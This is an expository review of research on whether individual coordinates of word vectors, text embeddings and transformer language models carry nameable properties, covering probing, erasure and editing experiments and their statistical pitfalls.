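Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, object that scores computed from the vectors alone may not match human judgement. They wanted an automatic method that still relied on people's ideas of what belongs together, so they took educational word lists from the web and removed those that were too specific, such as good luck symbols, or whose words shared only a part of speech. The resulting dataset, SEMCAT, has 6,559 different words in 110 categories, averaging 91 words each. The categories are broader than dictionary classes. "Cooking", for example, includes "bake", "dough" and "oil".

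Şenel and colleagues then trained GloVe vectors with 300 coordinates on English Wikipedia, kept the 50,000 most frequent words, and scored each of the 33,000 pairs of a coordinate and a category.

A category's average value on a coordinate can be badly misleading as a score unless it is compared with the average for the whole vocabulary. Words in the "jobs" category average 0.38 on coordinate 221 and 0.44 on coordinate 57. The whole vocabulary averages 0.37 on coordinate 221, so the job words are no different there from other words. On coordinate 57 the vocabulary averages −0.05, well below the job words.

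Comparing the averages is still not enough, because coordinates and categories also differ in spread. The "car" words average −0.08 on coordinate 133, almost the same as the vocabulary's −0.04. But the car words are closer together, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.15, against 0.35 for the vocabulary.

To capture both kinds of difference, Şenel and colleagues used the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two bell curves overlap. If the category's words have average μ_p and standard deviation σ_p, and all other words have μ_q and σ_q, the distance is

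¼ ln[¼ (σ_p²/σ_q² + σ_q²/σ_p² + 2)] + ¼ (μ_p − μ_q)² / (σ_p² + σ_q²)

The first term compares the spreads and is zero when they are equal. The second compares the averages, and a given gap between them adds less when the words' values are widely scattered. The formula assumes that the values follow bell curves. Of the 300 coordinates, 255 passed a test for that shape and the other 45 came close.

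If we use the whole vocabulary's figures for all the other words, the first term for the car words on coordinate 133 is about 0.161 and the second about 0.003, so nearly all of the score comes from the spread. For the job words, if all the standard deviations are 0.35, the distance is about 0.245 on coordinate 57 and 0.0001 on coordinate 221, even though the plain averages were nearly equal.

Even when the distance is high, we can't always read the category from the coordinate. About two-thirds of the car words should lie between −0.23 and 0.07 on coordinate 133, but so should about a third of the whole vocabulary, or more than 16,000 words. Since the car words are in the middle, neither raising nor lowering the coordinate would make a word more car-like.

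### Concentrated and spread categories

Across the 33,000 coordinate-category pairs, Şenel and colleagues found that most categories, including "animals" and "tools", were spread over many coordinates, while "math" was concentrated in a few. Coordinate 2 mainly represented the sciences, coordinate 45 represented housing, rooms and sciences, and coordinate 6 represented many categories weakly. Categories of closely related words, such as metals, had the highest total scores, and categories of loosely related words, such as pirates, had the lowest.

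They also tested whether the scores could identify words in a category that weren't used to compute them. For each category, they computed the scores from 60% of the words and used those scores as weights to pick out the other 40% from the vocabulary. Keeping the 25 largest weights per category worked better than using the category's average vector, however many coordinates of the average they kept. This is good evidence that the scores capture real information about the categories, but the result comes from 25 coordinates combined rather than a single one.

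Şenel and colleagues measured how readable each coordinate is by checking how much of a word category appears among its highest or lowest words. For a category of n words, they calculated what share of the category was among the 5n highest words, then did the same for the 5n lowest. Each coordinate's score is its best result from any category at either end, and the final score is the average over all coordinates. For comparison, they also scored vectors of random numbers and vectors they had built from the SEMCAT categories.

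| Number of categories used | Random vectors | GloVe | Vectors built from the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.3% | 8.4% | 38.9% |
| 70 | 4.8% | 10.8% | 59.0% |
| 110 | 5.1% | 12.0% | 71.3% |

The GloVe score is more than twice the random baseline, although the researchers describe the two as close, and the gap widens as they add categories. But 12% is still low. For a category of 91 words, it would mean that only about 11 appear among the 455 most extreme words on the category's best-fitting coordinate. The last column is a less useful comparison because its vectors come from the same categories that the score uses.

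Şenel and colleagues trained GloVe a second time with different random starting values. They report nearly identical results apart from the order of the coordinates, with a similar number of peaks and similar total scores for each category, but do not show the data. So at a minimum, coordinate 2 may stand for the sciences in one set of vectors and for something else in the next.

The reported similarities don't establish that the second run produced the same axes in a different order. If it had, that would suggest that training favours those axes. But rotating the axes preserves the total squared distance between a category's average and the vocabulary's average, so we would expect similar total scores even if the two runs used quite different axes. To check, someone would have to look for pairs of coordinates, one from each run, that give similar values to the same 50,000 words.

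### One coordinate or the whole vector

A related method, QVEC, gives each coordinate a label. In *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment*, Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015) took 41 broad categories, such as animals, food and verbs of motion, from the lexical database WordNet. They used a text with hand-labelled word senses to calculate how often each of 4,199 words falls into each category. "Duck" scores 0.31 for animal and 0.69 for motion, while "chicken" scores 0.33 for animal and 0.67 for food.

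QVEC compares each coordinate x_i with each property s_j using the correlation r, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. It labels the coordinate with the property that correlates best and adds up the results:

QVEC = Σ_i max_j r(x_i, s_j)

One property can label several coordinates, but no coordinate gets more than one label.

GloVe vectors with 300 coordinates scored 34.4, and the best plain word2vec vectors scored 40.3. Dividing these scores by 300 gives an average best correlation of about 0.11 for GloVe and 0.13 for word2vec. Pure noise would give about 0.03, because the highest of 41 chance correlations is usually a little above zero. The coordinates are therefore somewhat related to the categories, but a typical one shares only 1% to 2% of its variance with the category it matches best.

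A weak correlation can still produce a convincing word list. In a word2vec model with 50 coordinates, one coordinate was labeled as body nouns with a correlation of 0.26, which leaves 93% of its variance unexplained by that property. Its top ten words include "amputated", "sprained", "lacerations", "cervical" and "abdominal". Someone who read only this list would probably call it the injury or medicine coordinate.

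Tsvetkov and colleagues designed QVEC mainly to predict which vectors work well in practice. Across 21 sets of 300-coordinate vectors, its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive. This correlation alone doesn't show that vectors work better when their individual coordinates line up with properties.

A later paper, *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer, 2016), undermines that reading. It criticises QVEC because the score depends on the choice of axes, which is generally arbitrary for word vectors, and because the score grows with the number of coordinates. Its replacement, QVEC-CCA, finds the weighted mix of all coordinates that correlates best with a weighted mix of the properties, so rotating the vectors doesn't change the score. QVEC-CCA's correlation with the sentiment results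 was 0.93. It predicted performance slightly better than QVEC for sorting newsgroup posts (0.77 against 0.74) and slightly worse for detecting metaphors (0.73 against 0.75). Since a score that doesn't depend on the axes predicts performance about as well, the information in the vectors probably matters more than whether it lies along single coordinates.

Chersoni and colleagues use the whole vector to predict how people rate a word. They had ratings for 534 words, on a scale from 0 to 6, for 65 features based on how the brain processes experience. "Dog" averages 5.35 for vision and 0.35 for cognition, while "love" averages 0.79 for vision and 4.52 for cognition. To predict each word's ratings, they used regression to learn weights for all the coordinates from the other 533 words.

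The average rank correlation per feature between predicted and real ratings was 0.69 for GloVe, 0.74 for standard word2vec vectors and 0.77 for the best models, which included BERT. Random vectors scored −0.01 in the same procedure, so the result does not come from fitting 300 weights to a small number of words. The predictions were best for social, causal and cognitive features, and weaker for space and time. Chersoni and colleagues suggest that text alone may not contain enough of what people learn from their senses.

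The gap between this result and QVEC's 0.11 is large, but its size is only a rough guide because the two studies used different vectors, words and properties. We should expect a gap like this if the properties lie along directions that don't line up with the axes.

Chersoni and colleagues also used the predicted ratings to interpret probes. They trained a classifier to tell living from non-living nouns using the 65 predicted ratings instead of the 300 coordinates. Its largest weights were on face, body, human, speech and the movement of living things. In a classifier for concrete versus abstract nouns, the largest weights were on shape, vision, weight, texture and touch. These features are much easier to understand than a list of coordinate numbers. However, the ratings for features such as face and body are presumably correlated, so a large weight on "face" does not show that the vectors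 represent faces separately from bodies.

### Searching hundreds of coordinates

A match between a coordinate and a category means less when it is the best of thousands. Even if no coordinate were related to any category, a statistical test at the usual 5% level would flag about 1,650 of the 33,000 pairings of a coordinate with a SEMCAT category. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which would lower it from 0.05 to about 0.0000015. Şenel and colleagues applied this correction when they tested the shape of the coordinates, but for the matches with categories they relied instead on the comparison with random vectors.

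Searching for the best match raises the score even for random vectors. The 455 highest words make up 0.9% of the vocabulary, so by chance they should include about 0.9% of the words in a 91-word category. The random vectors score 5.1% because the method tests 110 categories at both ends of each coordinate and keeps only the best of the 220 results.

Someone editing an embedding would usually search the other way, starting with a list of words and looking for the coordinate that fits it best. If 91 words are chosen at random, their average on any one coordinate will typically differ from the vocabulary's average by about 1/√91, or 0.1 standard deviations. But across 300 coordinates, the largest difference will usually be about 0.33 standard deviations. With only ten words, it will be almost one standard deviation. Anyone who searches 300 coordinates with a short list of feminine words will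 therefore nearly always find something that looks like a gender coordinate. One safeguard is to choose the coordinate using half of the words and test it on the other half.

Even a match that passes this check may not show that the axis is special. Suppose the average job word lies five standard deviations from the vocabulary's average, in a direction unrelated to the axes. The difference on a typical coordinate will be 5/√300, or about 0.29 standard deviations, and the largest of the 300 differences will be about 0.9. With 91 words, that largest difference is more than eight times what we would expect from random sampling, so it would remain significant after any reasonable correction and appear again with new job words. But after any other rotation, some other coordinate would match about as well.

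Şenel and colleagues used random numbers as a baseline, and these contain no categories along any direction. GloVe's higher score therefore shows that its vectors hold information about the categories, which the retrieval test had already shown, but not that training put this information on individual axes. To test whether the original axes are special, we would have to compare them with random rotations of the same vectors, as Elhage and colleagues did when they measured outliers.

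A coordinate that also outperformed the rotated versions would be a good measure of a property, at least for the kinds of words tested. It could still hold other properties, as coordinate 45 does with housing, rooms and sciences, and changing its value could then alter all of them. The correlation also would not show whether any program uses the coordinate. Finding that out takes an experiment, such as erasing the coordinate and measuring what the program then does worse.

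## Erasing a coordinate and measuring what a model loses

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky ran such an experiment in 2016 on two sets of 50-coordinate static word vectors, one from word2vec and one from GloVe. Word vectors make no predictions on their own, so they first trained small four-layer neural networks to predict properties of words from the vectors. Three tasks used labelled text: part of speech, named entities (such as people and places) and chunking, which marks where phrases begin and continue. The other tasks were to predict a word's prefix, suffix, shape (roughly its length), sentiment and frequency in Wikipedia.

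They then set one coordinate to zero in the test data, without retraining the network, and measured how the probability of the correct label changed. If P(e) is that probability for example e, and P(e, ¬d) is the probability after coordinate d is erased, the importance of d is the average over all examples of

[log P(e, ¬d) − log P(e)] / log P(e)

This is the relative change in log-likelihood. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the score is positive when erasing the coordinate lowers the probability. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 scores 0.32, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 scores 1.12. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 scores about 9, although it would hardly ever change the network's answer. A coordinate can therefore have high importance even if the network loses very few correct answers when it is erased.

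The score can also be negative. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky applied the same formula to whole words in film reviews, including a negative review that calls a film "a great deal of sizzle and very little steak". Erasing "great" scored −0.72 for one network, which means that the network gave the correct label a higher probability without the word. A score of that size would correspond, for example, to a rise from 10% to about 52%.

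### Coordinate 31 of GloVe

Some word2vec coordinates mattered for several tasks. In GloVe, coordinate 31 was dominant in almost all the tasks. When Li, Monroe and Jurafsky removed it and retrained the networks, coordinate 26 became dominant. When they removed both coordinates, importance spread across the remaining ones.

Coordinate 31 explains 55% of the variance in word frequency, and coordinate 26 explains 27%. Both matches are far stronger than QVEC's typical 1% to 2%. If the vectors varied about equally in all directions and the axes were random, a typical coordinate would explain at most 2% of the variance in frequency, and the best of the 50 would explain about 12%. Training therefore probably favoured these axes, possibly because of GloVe's optimiser, AdaGrad.

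GloVe vectors are also more likely than word2vec vectors to encode word frequency, because GloVe is trained to fit log co-occurrence counts, which are higher for common words, whereas word2vec's targets correct for frequency.

The table gives the networks' results with GloVe vectors. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for frequency, which is scored by mean squared error (lower is better).

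| Task | All 50 coordinates | Without 31 and 26 | All 50, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.2 | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| Named entities | 95.4 | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| Chunking | 92.1 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Prefix | 33.4 | 33.9 | 31.7 |
| Suffix | 20.8 | 20.9 | 23.9 |
| Sentiment | 85.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| Word shape | 25.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Frequency (error) | 0.349 | 0.413 | 0.861 |

Without the two coordinates, accuracy rose slightly on six tasks and fell by 0.6 points on word shape. Even the error in predicting frequency rose by only 18%, and it stayed far below the network's error of 1.059 with all 50 word2vec coordinates. The other 48 GloVe coordinates must therefore hold a lot of information about frequency too.

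Erasing a coordinate in a finished network measures how much that network relies on it, while retraining without the coordinate tests whether the same information is available elsewhere. The finished network relied on coordinate 31, but a retrained one could get the same information elsewhere, much as a retrained pronoun rule could use x₁ instead of x₂ in the made-up model with two gender coordinates.

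A coordinate's importance score depends on how the network was trained as well as on the word vectors. Dropout sets a random share of values to zero at each training step, here a fifth, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. With dropout, importance was much more even across the coordinates, although the word vectors were the same.

The study is good evidence that a single coordinate can carry a nameable property, but that property is a statistic of the text. The study does not show that coordinates carry concepts such as royalty or facts about a city, although later work on fact editing cites it as support for the premise that coordinates hold specific information.

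### A report of negation coordinates

The same group had made a stronger claim about meaning shortly before. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported that certain coordinates marked negation and quantification in a "surprisingly localist" way. The researchers had trained three recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update a running vector, here of 60 coordinates, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They plotted the vectors of short phrases as coloured bars and found that some coordinates consistently reversed when a phrase was negated.

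This is weak evidence for a claim about negation. Li and colleagues looked at a few phrases and did not erase the coordinates to test whether the networks still processed "not" correctly. The networks had also learned to predict sentiment, and "not good" differs from "good" in sentiment as well as negation, so a coordinate that tracked only sentiment would reverse too. Li and colleagues found that "not bad" was closer to the negative phrases than to the positive ones, and concluded that the network had not learned a fixed transformation for "not".

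Even if the coordinates did mark negation, this would not conflict with the rotation argument, because the plotted vectors are states inside a recurrent network. Their axes matter for the same reason that the axes of transformer neurons do.

The paper also introduced a way to score coordinates without erasing them. If S is the network's score for the correct class and e_d is the value of coordinate d in a word's vector, the saliency of the coordinate is

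|∂S / ∂e_d|

The absolute value of the gradient measures how much the score changes per unit of a very small change in a coordinate. One backward pass through the network computes it for all coordinates at once, whereas erasure needs a separate run for each.

However, the effect of a small change to a coordinate may not show how much the coordinate contributes. In the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", only the second clause had high saliency in the simplest network. Yet the network correctly rated the whole sentence very negative and the second clause alone positive, so it must have used the first clause. Li and colleagues suggest that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear networks.

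### Why zero can mislead

Erasing a coordinate by setting it to zero can make it look extremely important even when it carries no information. Suppose a coordinate equals 5 for every word, and a classifier multiplies it by 2 and uses the resulting 10 as a constant in its score. Setting the coordinate to zero would lower every score by 10 and could ruin the predictions. Setting it to its average, 5, would leave the scores unchanged.

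If a classifier gives a coordinate the weight w, replacing the coordinate's value x with v changes the score by w(v − x). These changes cancel out over all the words when v is the coordinate's average, but setting v to zero shifts the scores in one direction overall, and the shift grows with the average's distance from zero.

This could have affected the GloVe results. The public 50-coordinate file, which fits the study's description of its vectors, has 400,000 entries, according to Wolfram's *GloVe 50-Dimensional Word Vectors Trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword 5 Data*. *What is “unk” in the pretrained GloVe vector files (e.g. glove.6B.50d.txt)?* (2019), a reposted programming answer that can be checked against the file, gives the average of all the file's vectors. The average is −0.81 at coordinate 31 and 0.61 at coordinate 26, while most of the others are within 0.3 of zero. Because these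 two coordinates, which dominated the tasks, have averages unusually far from zero, zeroing them may have exaggerated their importance. The accuracy figures after retraining do not have this problem, because those models were trained without the coordinates.

Setting a coordinate to its average is usually safer, but it can also produce vectors unlike any the network has seen. If coordinates 31 and 26 both track word frequency, setting only one to its average leaves a very common word with one value typical of common words and one that isn't. The network's response may then be weak evidence of how it normally uses either coordinate. The average also depends on which words go into it. Most vocabulary entries are rare words, so the average over the vocabulary can be far from the average over ordinary text.

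### Deleting half the coordinates

More recent experiments remove many coordinates at once from text embeddings, which are single vectors for whole sentences or passages. Search engines use these vectors to find documents with vectors similar to the query's. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. They deleted coordinates instead of setting them to zero, partly because zeroing can affect coordinates differently depending on their range of values.

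The models kept 95% to 98% of their classification performance after a random half of the coordinates was deleted. On retrieval, five of the six kept 94% or more, and the sixth, Contriever, kept 87%. Results were similar across ten random choices of coordinates, and when the last coordinates in the list were deleted instead. E5-Mistral, which has 4,096 coordinates, kept 90% of its retrieval performance after the last 90% of them were deleted.

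Takeshita and colleagues tested and rejected three possible explanations: that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, that the coordinates are strongly correlated, and that a few outlier coordinates account for most of the performance. As models trained, their vectors spread out and their coordinates became less correlated, but the share of performance they kept when the vectors were halved stayed about the same. Deleting the outliers did no more damage in five of the six models than deleting the same number of other coordinates, and in E5-Mistral it slightly improved retrieval.

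Their explanation comes from deleting one coordinate at a time. Many of these deletions improved the results. In the E5-large model, 430 of the 1,024 did so on classification. Deleting coordinates at random would then remove both harmful and helpful ones, and the effects would largely cancel out.

But the individual effects are tiny. E5-large's classification score stayed between about 0.7140 and 0.7146 whichever coordinate was missing, and differences this small may depend on the particular test examples. No coordinate was harmful in all 13 retrieval datasets. In one model, more than 20% of coordinates were harmful in five datasets. But if each coordinate independently had a 40% chance of being harmful in each dataset, we would expect 22% to be harmful in exactly five. So these counts are weak evidence that particular coordinates are harmful in general.

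There may be a simpler explanation for much of the robustness. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so twice the sum over a random half of them is an estimate of the whole, much as a poll estimates an election result. If two vectors have length 1 and their values are spread evenly over d coordinates, keeping m of them at random changes the cosine by roughly

√((1 − m/d) / m)

Keeping 512 of 1,024 coordinates gives an error of about 0.03, and keeping 410 of 4,096 gives about 0.05. Neither error would reorder documents much unless their scores were close. On this account, how many coordinates remain matters more than which ones, as we would expect if information is spread across the axes.

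Retrieval quality falls quickly when few coordinates remain. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026), five models whose embeddings had 2,048 to 4,096 coordinates kept 94% to 98% of their retrieval quality with 512. With 64, one of them kept 80.4% and another only 62.5%. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that two models did almost as well at classification with only 8 coordinates as with all of them. Sorting texts into a few classes requires fewer distinctions than finding one document among thousands.

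Developers can also use Matryoshka representation learning (MRL) to train a model to put the most useful information first. MRL applies the training objective to the first 64 coordinates, the first 128 and so on, as well as to the whole vector. This makes the order of the coordinates matter, but does not give any of them a nameable meaning. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they used MRL. The models without it usually did better until about 80% of the coordinates were removed, so robustness to losing coordinates does not depend on special training.

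Because of this redundancy, changing one coordinate of a text embedding by an ordinary amount will barely affect what the vector is similar to. Individual coordinates could still have narrow meanings, since deleting one that held a single fact about a city would hardly change an average over 26 datasets.

Deleting coordinates does more damage in language models that generate text. Takeshita and colleagues deleted half of the final vector, which the model uses to score the next token, in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama fell from 68% to about 58% and Qwen from 72% to 71%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both fell from about 76% to below 5%, whichever half was missing. One likely reason is that a worked solution needs a long series of correct tokens, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one. If each token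 had a 97% chance of being right, a 100-token solution would be error-free only about 5% of the time.

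## Single coordinates inside transformer language models

Erasing coordinates one at a time can miss a property that several of them carry together. Testing every combination is impossible, because a vector with 768 coordinates has more than 10^60 different sets of 35, so researchers first rank the coordinates, usually with a probe, and test only the highest-ranked ones. Their papers often call a coordinate a neuron, even when it belongs to a layer's output rather than the inside of a feed-forward block.

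### Ranking coordinates with a probe

The simplest ranking comes from the weights of a linear classifier. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained classifiers to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from its vector x. The score for each label is a weighted sum, θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, and the coordinates with the largest weights rank highest. Training minimised the classification error plus a penalty:

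λ₁ × (|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|) + λ₂ × (θ₁² + … + θ_d²)

The absolute values push the classifier towards using few coordinates. The squares make it spread weight across correlated coordinates instead of keeping one and dropping its near-duplicates.

The vectors came from recurrent networks for translation and language modelling, and the top words on some coordinates were mostly related. In an English–French model, the top ten words on coordinate 1925 were nine names of months and "presidential". On coordinate 1960 they included "no", "not", "nothing" and "nor", but also "appeal".

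The higher-ranked coordinates were more useful. A classifier retrained on the top 10% tagged English words in a translation model with 89.1% accuracy, against 93.5% with all the coordinates, but one retrained on the bottom 10% still reached 80.6%. Guessing each word's most frequent tag gives 91.6%, so much of the accuracy could come from recognising the word.

Weights can also be a poor guide to importance. If someone divided a coordinate by ten throughout, the classifier would need a weight ten times as large to use it in the same way. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, ranked coordinates by how well they predict a property instead. For each value v of the property, such as past tense, their probe fits a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ_v and covariance Σ_v to the vectors h. The probability of v is then proportional to

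p(v) × N(h; μ_v, Σ_v)

The researchers can train the probe just once, because they can test any subset of coordinates by deleting the other entries from μ_v and Σ_v. They start with no coordinates and repeatedly add the one that most improves predictions on new words. Choosing 50 of 768 coordinates this way with an ordinary neural probe would require training about 38,400 probes.

They applied the method to grammatical properties in 36 languages. On average, after about 35 of the 768 coordinates in multilingual BERT's final layer, adding more helped little. For fastText, a set of static word vectors, the number was about 10. Two BERT coordinates largely separated past from present tense in English. These counts are approximate, partly because many coordinates don't follow bell curves. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) points out that, as a symptom of this, the probe's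 estimate of the available information sometimes falls when a coordinate is added, although the true amount can't fall.

The choice of coordinates matters more for some properties than for others. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) joined all of BERT's layers into one vector of 9,984 coordinates, trained linear classifiers on it and then zeroed 80% of the coordinates without retraining. For parts of speech, keeping the top 20% gave 90.2% accuracy, while keeping a random 20% gave 28.5%. For more complex labels describing a word's role in the sentence structure, a random 20% did nearly as well as the top 20%, with 71.1% accuracy compared with 75.1%.

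### Encoded and used information

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested for this by changing the top coordinates in a ranking and then running the rest of the model. They compared the two probe-based rankings with a simpler one, made by averaging the vectors for each value of a property and ranking the coordinates by how far the averages differ.

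They first showed that a probe's accuracy is an unreliable measure of how well it ranks coordinates. In some tests on multilingual BERT, the bell-curve probe did better with a random ranking, or even with its own ranking reversed, than the linear probe did with its own best coordinates. The bell-curve probe was partly memorising which words had which labels.

They then changed word vectors in layers 2, 7 and 12 and looked at the word the model produced. An edit that targets tense succeeds if it turns "makes" into "made", because only the tense changes. Turning "makes" into "prepared" is an off-target effect.

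In most tests, zeroing up to about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, did not change the output. When zeroing more coordinates caused errors, the model mostly produced common words such as "and", and eventually punctuation.

Shifting the coordinates worked much better. To change a word from value z to value z′, they added to each chosen coordinate j

α_j × (q_j(z′) − q_j(z))

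where q_j(z) is the coordinate's average for words with value z. The multiplier α_j was 8 for the top coordinate and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates changed 49% of the outputs. In 37% of all cases the result was the right word in the wrong gender, as intended, so about a quarter of the changes were off target. Zeroing the same 50 coordinates changed only 1% of the outputs, none of them as intended.

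The ranking that did best in probing was not the best for editing. For Spanish gender in layer 12, editing 110 coordinates chosen by the bell-curve ranking made the intended change in 16% of cases, while editing 60 chosen by the simple difference of averages made it in 35%. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

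These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the shifted coordinates for grammar. They are weaker evidence that it stores grammar in particular coordinates, since even the best ranking needed 30 to 80 of them across the English and Spanish tests in the paper's main results. The top coordinate also moved by eight times the usual difference between the two values, which may produce vectors unlike any the model normally handles.

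### Coordinates for negation and definiteness

Karwa and Singh (2025) make the most detailed recent claim about named coordinates in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of nine properties. The sentences in each pair differ as little as possible. One negation pair is "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful", and one definiteness pair is "The bird flew away" and "A bird flew away". A control set contains pairs of unrelated sentences.

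They ran each sentence through BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, a model related to BERT, and averaged the final-layer vectors of its tokens. Each coordinate is therefore part of a contextual vector for a whole sentence. A coordinate that separates negated sentences from others may not encode negation in the token embedding of "not".

Each coordinate receives an importance score from three measures:

- A Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the coordinate shifts consistently. It takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. A consistent shift gives a small p-value, p.
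- Mutual information, M, measures how much the coordinate's value reveals about which of the two versions a sentence is, after sorting the values into ten bins.
- Recursive feature elimination trains a classifier repeatedly, dropping the least useful coordinates until 20 remain. R is the size of a surviving coordinate's weight, or 0 if the coordinate has dropped out.

The score is

0.6 × (−log p) + 0.2 × M + 0.2 × R

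after rescaling each part to run from 0 to 1. Karwa and Singh gave the Wilcoxon test the most weight because it predicted importance well in their own trials.

In BERT, coordinate 544 scored highest for negation, at 0.9987, and coordinate 180 scored the maximum of 1 for definiteness. The highest score in the control set was 0.37. A score of 1 means that a coordinate ranked first on all three measures, not that it separates the two kinds of sentence perfectly.

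To see how concentrated each property is, they trained a classifier on the top coordinate alone, then on the top two, and so on, until it reached 95% of the accuracy possible with all 768.

| Property | Coordinates needed: BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet | BERT accuracy, all coordinates | BERT accuracy, best 25 chosen for another set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality ("is" / "could be") | 4 | 1 | 16 | 99.8% | 96.5% |
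| Polarity ("passed" / "failed") | 8 | 28 | 6 | 97.8% | 89.5% |
| Quantity ("two" / "several") | 9 | 8 | 20 | 100% | 90.3% |
| Negation | 11 | 6 | 26 | 99.3% | 91.0% |
| Tense | 11 | 76 | 17 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| Intensifier ("easy" / "surprisingly easy") | 19 | 4 | 347 | 99.3% | 85.5% |
| Definiteness | 25 | 1 | 1 | 94.5% | 84.3% |
| Voice (active / passive) | 30 | 1 | 263 | 100% | 84.0% |
| Synonym | 392 | 26 | 7 | 74.0% | 61.8% |

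Fewer than 12 coordinates were enough for five of the nine properties in BERT, but the counts vary widely between models. Voice needed one coordinate in GPT-2, 30 in BERT and 263 in MPNet.

No clear coordinates emerged for synonyms. The pairs have no natural order ("calming" could as easily come second as "soothing"), so a classifier should identify which sentence came first only about half the time, but it reached 74% accuracy in BERT. The pairs must contain some accidental regularity, perhaps because Gemini tended to write the more common word first. Similar regularities could affect the other properties, where they would be harder to notice.

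The pairs for negation and definiteness are also ambiguous. Every negated sentence contains an added "not", and averaging over tokens includes that token's vector in the result. Coordinate 544 may therefore respond to the word "not" rather than to negation in general. Testing it on sentences with "never", "without" or "nobody" would help to distinguish the two.

### Would random coordinates do as well?

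Karwa and Singh infer from the small counts that particular coordinates encode particular properties, but the last column of the table casts doubt on this. For definiteness, the 25 coordinates that ranked highest for intensifiers gave 84.3% accuracy. The top 25 for definiteness itself reached the 95% threshold (about 89.8% accuracy), so choosing coordinates for the right property gained only about 5 or 6 percentage points. For polarity, the top 25 for negation gave 89.5%. They attribute this to the two properties' similar meanings, but similar meaning can't explain why the top 25 for tense gave 91% on negation.

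The paper reports no test with random subsets. The control set comes closest, because its pairs have nothing in common and the Wilcoxon test could not distinguish between the coordinates. The control set's top 25 coordinates scored 91.5% on tense, higher than the top 25 for any real property other than tense.

They also found that the 100 lowest-ranked coordinates in BERT did little better than chance, with accuracies between 46% and 64%. This shows that the ranking works, but it would work on arbitrary axes too. Suppose that negation shifts sentence vectors by 10 standard deviations in a direction unrelated to the axes, and that the coordinates vary independently and by equal amounts. A typical coordinate would then shift by 10/√768, or 0.36 standard deviations. If a set of coordinates has shifts s₁ to s_m, their combined separation is

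S = √(s₁² + … + s_m²)

and the best classifier's accuracy is the share of a bell curve that lies below S/2 standard deviations. The ten coordinates with the largest shifts would give about 95% accuracy, the 100 with the smallest about 57%, and a random 25 about 82%.

BERT's figures for negation are similar, with 11 coordinates reaching about 94% and the lowest 100 reaching 58%. The assumed 10 standard deviations were chosen to give results of this size, and real coordinates are not independent. Still, the example shows that a few coordinates can be enough even when none has a special meaning. As with GloVe's coordinates, a direct test would be to repeat the procedure on randomly rotated vectors.

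GPT-2 is harder to explain this way, because random axes would be very unlikely to put nearly all of voice, factuality or definiteness on one coordinate. But even in GPT-2, the top 25 coordinates for negation gave 99.8% on factuality, and those for intensifiers gave 99% on voice. So the most informative coordinates do not seem to be specific to one property.

Karwa and Singh leave erasing or editing the coordinates to future work, so their results show what the vectors contain, but not whether BERT uses coordinate 544 to process negation or whether changing it would negate a sentence.

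### Outlier coordinates

A few coordinates in transformers, called outlier coordinates, have large effects when researchers erase them. Their unusual size probably comes partly from the Adam optimiser. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) gives the usual definition of outlier coordinates as those whose values are consistently more than three or five times the standard deviation of all the coordinates.

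In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found two outlier coordinates in the standard BERT model, at positions 308 and 381. They zeroed the normalisation gain and bias for both coordinates in every layer, which changed 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. BERT's loss at predicting hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, equivalent to going from a choice among 10 equally likely words to a choice among 93. Zeroing two random coordinates raised the loss only to 2.31.

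The damage was just as clear when the researchers zeroed the coordinates after training BERT for specific tasks. Its score on judging how similar two sentences are fell by 44.1 points, but by only 1.6 points when they zeroed the coordinates before this training. As with GloVe's frequency coordinates, a network that depended on particular coordinates could learn to do without them when retrained.

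The position numbers mean little, since two public models with the same BERT design have outliers at different positions and with different signs. The outliers also don't seem to begin in the token embeddings, because zeroing the same positions in the input table made no significant difference to BERT's performance or its later vectors.

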